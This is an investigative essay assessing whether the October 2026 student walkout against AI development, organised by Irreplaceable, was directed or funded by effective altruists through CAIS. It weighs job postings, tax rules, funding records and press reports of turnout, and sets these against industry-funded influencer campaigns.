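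Weiss-Blatt's research supports a narrower claim than Sacks drew from it. Many advocacy groups share a few donors, which is a good reason not to count them as independent voices. But public distrust of AI extends far beyond those groups. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Some of them had surely heard the warnings that effective altruists paid to spread, but a poll can't distinguish them from people who had only used a chatbot or read the news.

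Critics pressed this argument much harder after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon denied having outside help, but *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, said a public relations firm was involved. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) went further, describing Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who joined the industry and then picked his moment, with support from effective altruists who knew how to handle the press. Goertzel accepted that the fear seemed heartfelt. Within days the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

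Other critics blamed different people. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of Anthropic were behind supposedly independent groups. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) pointed to people who had moved into AI safety from the fight against online disinformation. Some of these accounts are compatible, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But the publicity around Coxon cannot explain the walkout's origins, because he resigned five days after the Protos report, by which time Irreplaceable had already chosen its month and tactic and was hiring.

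The most detailed attempt to show coordination is Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026), published on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. Wang argues that effective altruists had planned to use events like those of that July to build support for a slowdown. He begins with the Hugging Face incident, which involved more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents and which the two companies disclosed on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced a bill on advanced AI. On 28 July, some 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the government to slow down automated AI development.

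Wang's evidence consists mostly of careers and donations. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has real ties to effective altruism, having had an account on its forum since 2015, spoken at one of its conferences in 2016, and been a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but that fund closed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director. He also connects Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute. That job is weak evidence of a plot to slow technological progress, because the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for celebrating it.

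The political donations are even weaker evidence. Wang notes that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first among Obernolte's. But the lists he cites, from the research group OpenSecrets, combine gifts from a company's employees with those from its political committee. They show that people at Anthropic liked both men, not that the company wrote their bills. If a bill appears two days after an incident, its sponsors may well have been drafting it beforehand. Preparing a bill in advance is less suspicious than it sounds when the subject is AI safety.

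Wang shows that some of the people who helped with the letter knew one another and shared donors, but not that they concealed this from the signatories, and the letter named both nonprofits. His summary of the alleged campaign lists the Hugging Face incident, the letter and Coxon's resignation. It leaves out Irreplaceable and the walkout, which had taken place across the country nine days earlier.

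Johnston replied to these critics by applying their own method to them. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups. He also found critics with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left.

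He has good evidence that people with money at stake were spreading the criticism. But he went looking for accounts that were already promoting it, so he can't say how much criticism there would have been without them. A jump after 8 September is also to be expected, since so many people were arguing about Coxon that week. Wang's timeline has a similar problem, because people tend to write letters and bills about AI just after an AI system has done something alarming. Lovely argued more simply in Obsolete that no astroturf campaign could get a post over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. That doesn't rule out a publicist helping to launch a post that then spread by itself.

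### The conservative group with a left-wing "hidden hand"

In July, before Irreplaceable existed, critics who opposed a slowdown had made a similar accusation against Humans First, a group that protests against data centres and calls itself conservative. Its public face is Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party movement. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion* (Curtis, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, called the group's conservative label a lie and said Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats were behind it. The article took most of its evidence from a Fox News report published the same day, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026).

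The evidence that Greens or Democrats were behind the campaign is weak. A chapter of the Illinois Green Party helped to organise a protest outside Chicago, a congressional candidate affiliated with the party organised another, and some protesters in Gilroy, California, carried signs against immigration enforcement. Data centres annoy people of all parties, so a national day of protest would attract some Greens no matter who started it. Fox also found that crowds at five of the protests were small, which is some evidence of the group's strength but not of who sponsors it.

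Further down, Curtis quotes much more relevant evidence. Incorporation records listed CAIS staff as the first employees of Humans First, and CAIS had lent the group money to get started. Wise would connect the same nonprofit with Irreplaceable six weeks later. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit, not part of the Green Party, and Curtis doesn't explain how its loan fits with her headline. In June, the Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had drawn the more natural conclusion that effective altruists had built Humans First, but it also called the group a "censorship vehicle", which the loan does not support.

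Curtis had help from the Innovation Council, a group that supports President Trump's AI plan. She opened her article by praising the group and reproduced one of its posts mocking the turnout. Innovation Council Action, which has almost the same name, was among the groups that Johnston found promoting the backlash against AI safety. Innovation Council Action was also connected to some of the mostly undisclosed influencer campaigns described in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation of more than 80 people who were probably taking money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Johnston writes for Model Republic, which takes a side in this dispute, but undisclosed payments for opinions are closer to astroturfing than a Green Party chapter hosting a protest is.

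The loan to Humans First supports the critics' case against Irreplaceable better than anything in the Protos report about FTX, though Wise does not mention the group. If the forum post was right about Irreplaceable's origins, CAIS helped start two popular movements within about a year, one aimed at conservatives and the other mostly at progressives. Together, the two groups look more like a strategy than either does alone, and they are the best reason to suspect that the walkout began with a decision in San Francisco rather than with student anger.

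A loan does not give the lender permanent control, however. By late August Fox itself was covering Humans First as Kremer's project, in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026), a report on her bus tour against data centres. In October the group published an "America First" AI platform that called for export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). The simpler explanation for the platform is that Kremer's conservatives were by then writing their own demands, not, as a cynic would say, that CAIS had found the right message for the right audience. Effective altruists are unlikely to want visa restrictions, given that some of them have campaigned for open borders.

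## How close the ties to effective altruism were

Irreplaceable's alleged tie to effective altruism is almost entirely through CAIS. Wise named no effective altruist donor to Irreplaceable, and nobody appears to have found one since. Critics rely instead on an employee with jobs at both Irreplaceable and CAIS, a sentence about where Irreplaceable began, and CAIS's history of taking money from effective altruists.

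### An employee with two jobs

Jeremy Ornstein is the only person press reports place at both organisations. His role at Irreplaceable is well established. Wise matched him to the campaign strategist in the Frame Fellowship's announcement, and KQED reported that he led the San Francisco rally as an organiser for the group.

Ornstein's position at CAIS is less clear. Wise wrote that he "concurrently serves" there and mentioned The Atlantic in the same sentence, but the word "serves" links to a LinkedIn profile. People seldom claim employers they don't have, so this is probably true. But Wise gives no job title, starting date or hours, any of which could change what the position implies. If CAIS was paying Ornstein while he planned protests for Irreplaceable, it was in effect donating his time. But the overlap means very little if he was moving from one job to the other that summer and hadn't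 updated his profile.

Ornstein came to AI from climate organising. According to *Meet the Fellows*, he had been the Sunrise Movement's "public narrative lead", co-writing viral adverts and training hundreds of spokespeople. The biography mentions no earlier work in effective altruism. An AI group that wanted to reach the public would have had good reason to hire him whatever he thought of effective altruism.

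The fellowship was Ornstein's third commitment that autumn. It ran in person in San Francisco from 7 September to 15 November, so the walkout fell in its seventh week. Ornstein's project was *Human Intelligence*, a show that would put big questions about AI to strangers in the street. Fellows got access to production money and introductions to funders, so the AI safety world was giving at least a small subsidy to one of Irreplaceable's staff. Some of the other fellows went to work with organisations, including one with CAIS and one with Humans in Control. They were apparently on the "Amplifier" track, which embeds fellows in AI safety groups to spread the groups' messages. The fellowship's co-founder had advertised this track in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Ornstein's entry doesn't list a host organisation.

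A shared strategist makes it easy for two organisations to exchange plans, and CAIS almost certainly knew about the walkout before it was in the news. But the overlap doesn't show whether either organisation directed the other. Phil Aroneanu ran Irreplaceable, and his published biography lists climate and civil liberties work but nothing from effective altruism.

### Where Irreplaceable began

Wise reported the forum post accurately on the main point. The post's earlier title began "Can these communicators change the world's understanding of", and the phrase "AI Safety Communicators", which Wise quoted, does not appear in the current text under the new title. The line about CAIS does appear, and it is more specific than Wise's paraphrase. *Meet the Fellows* says Irreplaceable started at CAIS "as a cross-partisan grassroots movement on AI".

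Neither Irreplaceable nor CAIS appears to have publicly confirmed or denied this. Irreplaceable's homepage does not mention CAIS, and its careers notice and advertisement for organisers do not name CAIS or any funder. CAIS was not on the walkout's list of partners either. The claim therefore rests on one sentence by an outside organisation, the fellowship. The fellowship was well placed to know, since its co-founder had run campaigns with CAIS and it had just admitted Irreplaceable's strategist, who probably supplied the details himself. But it also had a small reason to exaggerate, because readers of an effective altruist forum would think better of a group that began at CAIS.

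The claim also fits what CAIS was doing at the time. Its job notice for a *Special Projects Manager* describes someone who works with its top executives to find new initiatives, writes briefs and budgets for them, and launches them. CAIS had already lent money to start Humans First. In June 2026 it set up the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organization meant to connect AI developers with the national security agencies, according to its press release, *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* (2026).

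CAIS had been planning popular campaigning since at least 2025, when it appointed the podcaster John Sherman as director of public engagement. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, CAIS promised emotional video adverts, work with influencers, and "grassroots community engagement and partnerships". Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the same announcement that the public deserved to "have a say in the matter" of superintelligence. "A say" later became the first of Irreplaceable's three aims. The phrase is too common to prove anything, but the announcement shows that CAIS wanted something like Irreplaceable more than a year before the group existed.

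Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, wanted the same thing as CAIS. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the field now needed people to explain its findings to everyone else. He had already appeared in a viral video with Bernie Sanders about the threat of superhuman AI.

Humans in Control (HIC), another of the walkout's partners, is the closest parallel to Irreplaceable's reported origin. HIC wrote on the effective altruism forum that Vael Gates had founded it because grassroots advocacy seemed to be an important gap. Once the work became building an organisation over several years, HIC brought in Jon Warnow, the climate organiser, to run it. If Irreplaceable followed the same path, people worried about AI risk had the idea and then handed it to a professional from the climate movement. That is a plausible reading of "originated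 from", but nobody has documented such a handover at Irreplaceable.

The project also seems to have changed along the way. A fellowship described it as "cross-partisan" in late August, but by October Irreplaceable was collecting donations through ActBlue and marching with a mostly progressive alliance. The fellowship may have been repeating an old description. But if CAIS did design a movement for both parties, Irreplaceable had moved somewhat away from that design by October, which is some evidence that other people were making the decisions by then.

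CAIS issued a press release for the Frontier Security Institute but does not seem to have issued one for Irreplaceable. A possible innocent explanation is that its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls itself nonpartisan and works to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI", so it would gain little in Washington from having its name on a protest with the Sunrise Movement. Even if that was the reason, students deciding whether to join would have lacked information that many of them would have wanted.

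### What Irreplaceable may keep private

Irreplaceable's public material does not make its legal form fully clear. KQED and a job-board listing for Irreplaceable's *Distributed Organizer* post both called it a nonprofit, which in American usage covers several kinds of organisation with different rules. If Irreplaceable's Education Fund and Action Fund are the usual pair, the first is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and the second a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). CAIS has this structure, with its Action Fund as the 501(c)(4).

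The two forms exist because Congress attached conditions to the tax deduction for charitable gifts. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct what they give, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. A campaign that wants to educate students in October and then press Congress for a law has an ordinary reason to set up both.

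Neither kind has to name its donors to the public. Both file an annual return, Form 990, with a schedule of large contributions, but they can remove donors' names and addresses from the public copy. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give the names to the tax agency either, although it must keep them in its records. Private foundations and political committees cannot withhold donors' names in this way.

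This privacy has had legal protection since at least 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because exposure would have put Black activists in danger from employers and mobs. In 2021 the court relied on the same principle when it struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The principle also protects a billionaire who wants to fund a protest privately. Irreplaceable's silence about its donors is legal and common, and it doesn't show whether the money came from Dustin Moskovitz or from a retired teacher.

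Irreplaceable launched on 28 August and wanted its organisers to start on 1 September. Its *Distributed Organizer Contractor* notice offered full-time pay of $2,000 a week for six to eight weeks and gave each organiser a dozen flagship campuses. On those terms, nine organisers could cover a little over 100 campuses for $108,000 to $144,000. Fewer might have been enough, because the group expected some campuses to sign up on their own. The wages would have been in addition to salaries for the permanent staff, a political partnerships team and a programme for online creators.

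Small donors could not have put up that money in the four days after the launch, so somebody had almost certainly given or promised a substantial sum beforehand. This weakens the idea that ordinary Americans were already funding the movement, but it doesn't point to effective altruists in particular. A climate foundation, a union or a single rich supporter could easily give a few hundred thousand dollars, and Aroneanu had spent two decades among people who raise money from all of them.

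### Looking for a grant from the funders' side

No funder appears to have announced a grant to Irreplaceable by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that there was no grant, because the documents most likely to show one were not yet due. The dates in the table are based on the assumption that each organisation's financial year is the calendar year.

| Document | What it could reveal | When it becomes public |
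|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable's application for charity status | Whether it took over another organisation's activities | After approval; a new charity has 27 months to apply |
| Irreplaceable's Form 990 for 2026 | Income, spending, directors and top salaries, without donors' names | Due 17 May 2027, or 15 November with an extension |
| CAIS's Form 990 for 2026 | Grants of more than $5,000, and any organisation that CAIS controls | The same dates |
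| A private foundation's return for 2026 | Every grant, with the recipient and the sum | The same dates |
| Federal lobbying reports | Outside bodies that help to pay for and direct its lobbying | Every quarter, if it employs lobbyists |

CAIS's tax return is the most useful one to check, because CAIS has to list any grant of more than $5,000 that it made to Irreplaceable in 2026, even if Irreplaceable doesn't disclose it. A loan is easier to miss, because a charity can report the total it is owed without naming each borrower. Staff time is even easier to miss, because the salary of someone who spends half the week on another group's campaign appears in the accounts as an ordinary salary.

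Several effective altruist funders also publish grants voluntarily. Coefficient Giving keeps an online database, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the results of its grant rounds. A grant to Irreplaceable in either would show a direct financial tie. But Coefficient Giving adds grants with a delay and does not publish every one, so finding no grant there in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that none was made that summer.

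A donor who wants to stay hidden can also use a donor-advised fund. The donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go. The charity's tax return lists the grant to the recipient but doesn't link it to the donor. Rich people can also give through private companies, which don't publish their tax returns. So even in late 2027, a search of the records could prove that effective altruists paid for Irreplaceable, but finding no such payment wouldn't rule it out.

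Irreplaceable may not file separately. Many new campaigns operate as projects of an established nonprofit, known as a fiscal sponsor, which receives their donations and employs their staff. If the two funds work like that, their income won't be separately visible in the sponsor's much larger accounts.

### CAIS and its donors

CAIS's funding from effective altruists is the best-documented link in the dispute. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recorded a grant of $5.16 million for CAIS's general support in late 2022. It added about $1.4 million in early 2023, mainly for a fellowship that brought philosophers to work on AI risk, and roughly $4 million in general support that spring. The grants total about $10.6 million in less than a year, a very large sum for an organisation founded in 2022.

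CAIS received the $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, according to the bankruptcy lawyers' filing of October 2023. The lawyers did not accuse CAIS of knowing about the fraud, and few recipients of Sam Bankman-Fried's donations could have known about it in the summer of 2022.

Given these grants, it is fair to say that effective altruists helped to build CAIS. Wise's phrase "effective altruism-funded" also implies that the support continued in 2026, but he gives no source for that. The large grants on record predate Irreplaceable by more than three years, and CAIS has since looked for new donors. When it announced Josué Estrada's appointment as chief operating officer, it said his job was to connect technical communities with "mission-driven funders". It did not name these funders, and they may well have included effective altruists.

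Hendrycks's relationship with the movement is mixed. In a 2023 profile in The Boston Globe, he credited 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that William MacAskill co-founded, with steering him towards AI safety, but he denied being an advocate of effective altruism. The denial was convenient months after FTX failed, but what he did afterwards makes it more believable. CAIS's advertisement for a *Technical Executive Assistant* describes him as an adviser to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, and Devin Kim, whom CAIS appointed president in June 2026, also came from xAI. CAIS has also opened an institute for the national security agencies, so it has plainly moved into other circles.

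CAIS nonetheless has ties to effective altruism. The two have shared donors and a central concern, and *Meet the Fellows* shows that people who recruit through the movement's forum still saw CAIS as a natural place to send a fellow in 2026. But someone can work at CAIS, or adopt one of its ideas, without belonging to the movement. Effective altruism has no membership list, and many people who work on AI risk reject the label.

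### From CAIS's donors to control of Irreplaceable

If Irreplaceable did begin at CAIS, then effective altruists helped to bring it about, at least indirectly, because their early grants built the organisation where someone thought of it. That origin would also help explain why a group led by climate campaigners made existential risk one of its three main concerns. A student who asked whether effective altruism had anything to do with the walkout should have been told that there was some connection.

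That would not mean effective altruist donors paid for the walkout, because CAIS had probably spent most of the money from 2022 and 2023 by the time anyone there was planning Irreplaceable. To connect the donors to the walkout itself, critics would need to find a newer grant, either to Irreplaceable or to CAIS while it was supporting the group, and Wise's report includes no such grant.

Under US tax rules, one nonprofit controls another if it can replace most of the other's directors, or if its own directors, staff and agents make up a majority of the other's board. Nobody has shown that either is true of CAIS and Irreplaceable. One strategist working for both falls well short of control, since a strategist normally answers to the executive director.

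A funder can have a great deal of influence without meeting that definition. If one donor supplied most of Irreplaceable's first-year budget, Aroneanu would have had to consider that donor's wishes even if nobody gave him instructions. This is the most plausible way for effective altruists to have had power over the group, and without disclosure it can't be ruled out. Their power would depend on how easily Irreplaceable could replace the money. A director with long experience in climate fundraising could probably find other backers more easily than a group of AI researchers could.

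Those who help start an organisation can also soon lose control of it. 350.org helped the Sunrise Movement to grow, yet few people would say that it controls Sunrise today, and Humans First seems to have been writing its own demands by October despite CAIS's loan. Some people in AI safety even recommended giving up some control. The essay in Transformer on the field's need for a public base suggested that traditional advocates might have to "cede enough control of their narrative" to benefit from popular anger. Advocates who took that advice would have to accept that a movement they started might say things they disliked.

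The demand for a freeze is some evidence that this happened. CAIS's lobbying arm wanted America to keep its lead in AI, while Irreplaceable was calling for a halt to AI development. If CAIS was in control, it was paying one group to undermine the other. This could have been deliberate, since campaigners sometimes count on a radical demand to make a moderate one look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. But no published document suggests that CAIS had such a plan, and it would have been taking a considerable risk with its Republican contacts.

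Inferring control from a chain of associations can also lead to implausible conclusions. The same method would link Irreplaceable to xAI through CAIS and Hendrycks, and suggest that Musk's company was behind a protest to stop companies like itself. The links to effective altruism are stronger, since they include large donations and a shared fear of extinction, but they too show connections to an organisation rather than control of it.

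The evidence supports a fairly close tie between Irreplaceable and CAIS, which probably had a role in its founding, and a looser tie between Irreplaceable and effective altruism. Irreplaceable could have cleared up most of the remaining doubt by naming its first donors and explaining what CAIS had contributed. HIC told the forum's readers who had founded it and why, and invited donations there, yet it could still join the walkout as a partner.

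## Whether students took part of their own accord

Much of the suspicion that students were not acting for themselves comes from Irreplaceable's job advert for organisers at $2,000 a week. Wise wrote in Protos that each organiser would coordinate about a dozen flagship campuses, contact large numbers of people, form political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. He added that the group was recruiting student protest leaders, and someone reading quickly could easily have concluded that those students would get the $2,000 a week.

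The wage was for the organisers who would recruit and coach those leaders. Irreplaceable mentioned no payment to students in *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, the notice Wise was describing. It also assigned the political partnerships and the creator programme to separate teams that would work alongside the organisers. Wise merged these jobs, which made each organiser sound like a lobbyist and publicist as well as a recruiter.

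Wise left out some evidence that would have helped his case. Irreplaceable wanted organisers to make introductory calls that would "pitch students to lead local walkouts". It asked applicants how they would help a student turn a walkout of a few people into one of a few hundred, and whether they already knew students who might lead one. It warned them to expect low sign-ups and "flaky teammates". Organisers would also help campus leaders to "see themselves as part of a national movement", which suggests that such a movement may not yet have existed. So at many flagship campuses, the idea of a walkout probably came from outside, in a call or text from an organiser on a contract worth $12,000 to $16,000.

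But the organisers were also responsible for helping campuses that had signed up on their own, and Irreplaceable expected student leaders to help set goals and choose tactics. The group doesn't appear to have published how many campuses volunteered and how many were recruited, which would be the best evidence of who started the local walkouts.

### Paid organisers and paid protesters

Nobody seems to have produced evidence that Irreplaceable paid anyone to attend. Some of its paid organisers may have been students, since the job was remote, could take as little as 20 hours a week and was open to people still enrolled. Paying students to organise would still be different from hiring a crowd, but any classmates they led out of a lecture would have had a right to know they were paid.

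Paid crowds are hard to keep secret because everyone in them knows about the payment. In 2017 and 2018, a contractor working on behalf of the power company Entergy paid actors $60 each, or $200 for speaking parts, to attend public hearings in New Orleans and pose as residents who wanted a new gas plant. Some of the actors later told reporters, and the city council fined Entergy $5 million. If students at dozens of sites had been paid to walk out in October, many people could have exposed it, and students who were angry at being used would have had a good reason to.

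Most people get into politics because someone asks them to, which bears on the more realistic worry that students walked out only because a professional talked them into it. The political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady surveyed thousands of Americans about their political activity and concluded that people stay out because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. An organiser deals with the last of these reasons. A student who gets a call, agrees with the caller and gives up a class did not start the protest, but still chose to join it and could have refused without penalty.

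### How other campus protests were staffed

Paid campus organisers were common long before Irreplaceable. The Student PIRGs, a network of campus campaign groups that dates from the 1970s, advertised in *Become a Campus Organizer* for staff to work on more than 100 campuses, about the number Irreplaceable was aiming for. Recruits would help students run campaigns on wildlife and plastic waste. The climate movement, from which several of Irreplaceable's leaders came, also employs campus organisers. Sunrise Movement's *Schools Organizer*, a notice for two posts, offered $56,000 to $65,000 a year to people who would help "seed student hubs", coach the most successful ones and prepare for mass student strikes. Sunrise also paid stipends to some student organisers, which Irreplaceable is not known to have done.

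Irreplaceable's weekly rate comes to $104,000 over a full year, well above the top of Sunrise's range, although Sunrise's staff also got health insurance and at least 20 days' paid holiday, which contractors usually don't get. Irreplaceable probably paid more because it had only seven weeks to find leaders on campuses where it had no members, while Sunrise could add organisers to existing hubs.

Sunrise's staff were also meant to work with a "delegate body" of volunteer leaders when they adapted national campaigns for students. Irreplaceable described no such body. Its student leaders could shape the event on their own campus, but the group had chosen the tactic, the week and the demand before anyone recruited them. Sunrise's arrangement doesn't guarantee democracy, since volunteers can end up approving whatever the staff propose, but it at least gives members a place to object.

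Whether students or staff had the idea first also matters. In 2026, Irreplaceable's staff had the idea and then looked for students. The sit-ins of 1960 began with students. That February, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and within weeks students across the South were copying them. After that, Ella Baker, who ran the office of Martin Luther King's organisation, brought the leaders together at a conference and urged them to stay independent. They formed their own group, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. They had adult help and some of King's organisation's money, but the sit-ins had clearly not been the staff's idea.

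Other protests that year fit the Greensboro pattern better, though they were much smaller. Waging Nonviolence (2026) described a walkout at Rosamond High School in Southern California on 3 February to protest against the immigration agency ICE. Pupils made signs before lunch, handed them out at break, and had snacks and a first aid kit ready. Dozens left the campus for two hours. A national group may have inspired them, but pupils at the school did the work.

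A campaign from the previous autumn is closer to the October walkout. Students Rise Up, working with the American Association of University Professors and other groups, planned protests on more than 100 campuses for 7 November 2025, according to Common Dreams' *100+ US Campus Protests to Call Out Trump Attacks and Unaffordable Education* (2025). They opposed the Trump administration's "compact", a set of conditions it wanted universities to accept. PEN America's *Conversations on the Quad* counts more than 115 events that day, including teach-ins as well as walkouts and marches. Some gatherings were small. Figuera and Goodman's *Mount Holyoke students walk out in protest of Trump's Campus Compact* describes a "small crowd" at the gate of the Massachusetts college, where the local Sunrise group had called the walkout.

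Irreplaceable's staffing was ordinary compared with these campaigns, though unusually well paid and rushed. Unlike the older groups, it had few members on campus before the walkout date was set.

### Undisclosed payments on the industry's side

The best-documented concealed campaign in the AI debate that autumn favoured the industry. In November, Philip Dowdell of Model Republic traced at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers. Many of the articles the influencers shared on X attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and most of the rest argued against regulation.

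Dowdell found them by following links. An influencer would post a shortened web address, and anyone who clicked on it passed almost instantly through a second site before reaching the article. The second site's address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, which would let the firm count clicks and pay for them. Some of the final addresses also contained the words "urban_legend". Dowdell found an old copy of the firm's contract terms, from December 2023, in which the firm promised to pay creators for "conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, publicly invited others to become paid influencers.

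This is strong evidence that the posts ran through a system built to pay people, but weaker evidence of who the customers were. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement, and it named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The evidence connecting Innovation Council Action is partly that influencers promoted articles by one of its advisers. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic shares its social media accounts with the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, but other people can check the links. Dowdell also reported, against his own side's interest, that three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures, and someone may have been paying for those too.

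Like Irreplaceable, the two groups named in that investigation don't have to tell the public who funds them. But readers of an influencer's post thought it was that person's own opinion and had no reason to suspect a payment. A student who got a call from Irreplaceable's organiser could look up the group, find the job notice and work out that the caller was being paid. No one has shown that the people who then spoke to reporters as students were paid. Local newsrooms easily found the sponsor, and both News 12 and Boston 25 News named Irreplaceable in their coverage.

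Irreplaceable's creator programme could be the closest parallel to Urban Legend's campaigns. The group did not say in its notice whether creators would get money, training or just a list of talking points. If it paid creators and they praised the walkout without disclosing the payment, the programme would deserve the same criticism as those campaigns. US rules require influencers to disclose when a company pays them to promote a product, but there is no clear equivalent for political opinions, so either side could legally pay for endorsements without disclosure.

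### Reports from 20 October

Much of the press coverage of the walkout appeared before it happened, so the table separates advance notices from reports of what took place. The least certain entry is *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026), which covers a protest at San Diego State University that took place on the same day as the walkout but had no evident link to Irreplaceable.

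| Place | Event | Number of people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outside OpenAI | Rally | About two dozen | Report on the day, KQED |
| State University of New York at Purchase | Student walkout | Dozens | Report on the day, News 12 |
| Fordham University, New York | Student walkout | Not given | Report on the day, News 12 |
| Lincoln Center, New York | Rally by high school pupils | Not given | Photograph published in November |
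| San Diego State University | Protest against an OpenAI contract | Not given | Report on the day, Hyson |
| Los Angeles and Florida | Rallies | Not given | Mentioned by KQED |
| Massachusetts State House, Boston | Rally planned for students from seven campuses | Not given | Advance notice, Boston 25 News |

The San Francisco rally provides the least evidence about students. KQED described the people there as Bay Area activists, and the speakers it identified worked for Irreplaceable and Stop the AI Race. Stop the AI Race had been protesting in the city for months. On 21 March it brought dozens of people to Anthropic's headquarters and then to the offices of OpenAI and xAI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). On 17 September about two dozen people came to its rally outside a software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce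 in San Francisco*). So a national campaign with paid staff and more than 20 partner organisations drew about as many people to OpenAI as a local group had drawn to a conference a month earlier, and some of them were quite possibly the same people.

Purchase is a better test, because the protesters there were students. "Dozens" is vague, but the college has only a few thousand students, so 50 people would have been more than 1 per cent of them. A turnout of 1 or 2 per cent is respectable for a weekday protest, although it is far fewer people than the "few hundred" Irreplaceable had in mind when it questioned applicants. News 12 found that the protesters came from different majors, which suggests that the walkout extended beyond a single class or club.

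The Boston event could have been the day's biggest. Organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts to join professors and workers outside the State House from one o'clock to three. On the morning of the walkout, NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed the same seven campuses and speech topics in much the same words. The two notices almost certainly come from one announcement by the organisers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The turnout is unclear.

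Students at the San Diego protest wanted the California State University system to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI. The protest is most interesting if it was independent of Irreplaceable, because it would mean students were organising against AI on the same day without its help. If they were part of the walkout, they had still turned a national slogan into a demand on their own university. Either way, the protest suggests some initiative on campus, though the shared date makes complete independence a little hard to believe.

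### Fifty sites against a target of 100 colleges

The only national total in the coverage is KQED's figure of 50, which combines "U.S. cities and college campuses." Irreplaceable had set out to reach more than 100 colleges. It reached less than half its target, because the 50 included at least one rally, in San Francisco, that was not on a campus.

The figure probably came from the organisers, since a reporter outside OpenAI could not have counted rallies in Florida. It is also unclear what counts as one site. If the total counts the seven Boston-area campuses separately, a single rally at the State House could account for seven of the 50.

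Irreplaceable's walkout page gives little evidence of whether students took part of their own accord. Four days before the event, it listed 22 sites, including five of the Boston-area colleges, four in Maryland, and community walkouts in Leesburg, Georgia, and Portland, Maine. Purchase, Fordham and San Francisco were missing, though people turned out in each, so either the list was incomplete or many sites joined in the last few days. Every sign-up button led to the same general event, so students at Wisconsin and Rhode Island would have filled in the same form without learning where to meet. Four days before the event looks very late to be giving students no meeting place, given that the campaign had hired staff to look after a dozen campuses each.

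Irreplaceable does not appear to have published a total turnout. If the 50 sites drew an average of 25 to 100 people each, the total would be between 1,250 and 5,000. Reporters' counts at two sites suggest a total in the lower half of that range, but two sites are a poor sample. A big rally in Boston would raise the average, while sites that no journalist visited may have drawn a handful of people or nobody. Even 5,000 would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 19 million students in American colleges, and of the "millions of people" whom Irreplaceable hoped to bring into the fight during 2026.

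### Why students came and who led them

The students who spoke to reporters gave their own reasons. Ryan Dolinsky, a Purchase senior studying mathematics, computer science and social sciences, told News 12 of a fear that AI would take coding and other entry-level jobs before graduates could get them. Zoe Marks, another senior, worried about learning and complained that people could no longer write basic essays without AI. At Fordham, a first-year student called AI dangerous and unregulated. None of the three was quoted on extinction, the fear that connects Irreplaceable to effective altruism. Three students quoted by reporters can't represent a whole campus, let alone 50 sites, but their complaints sound more like what students say to one another than lines from a briefing.

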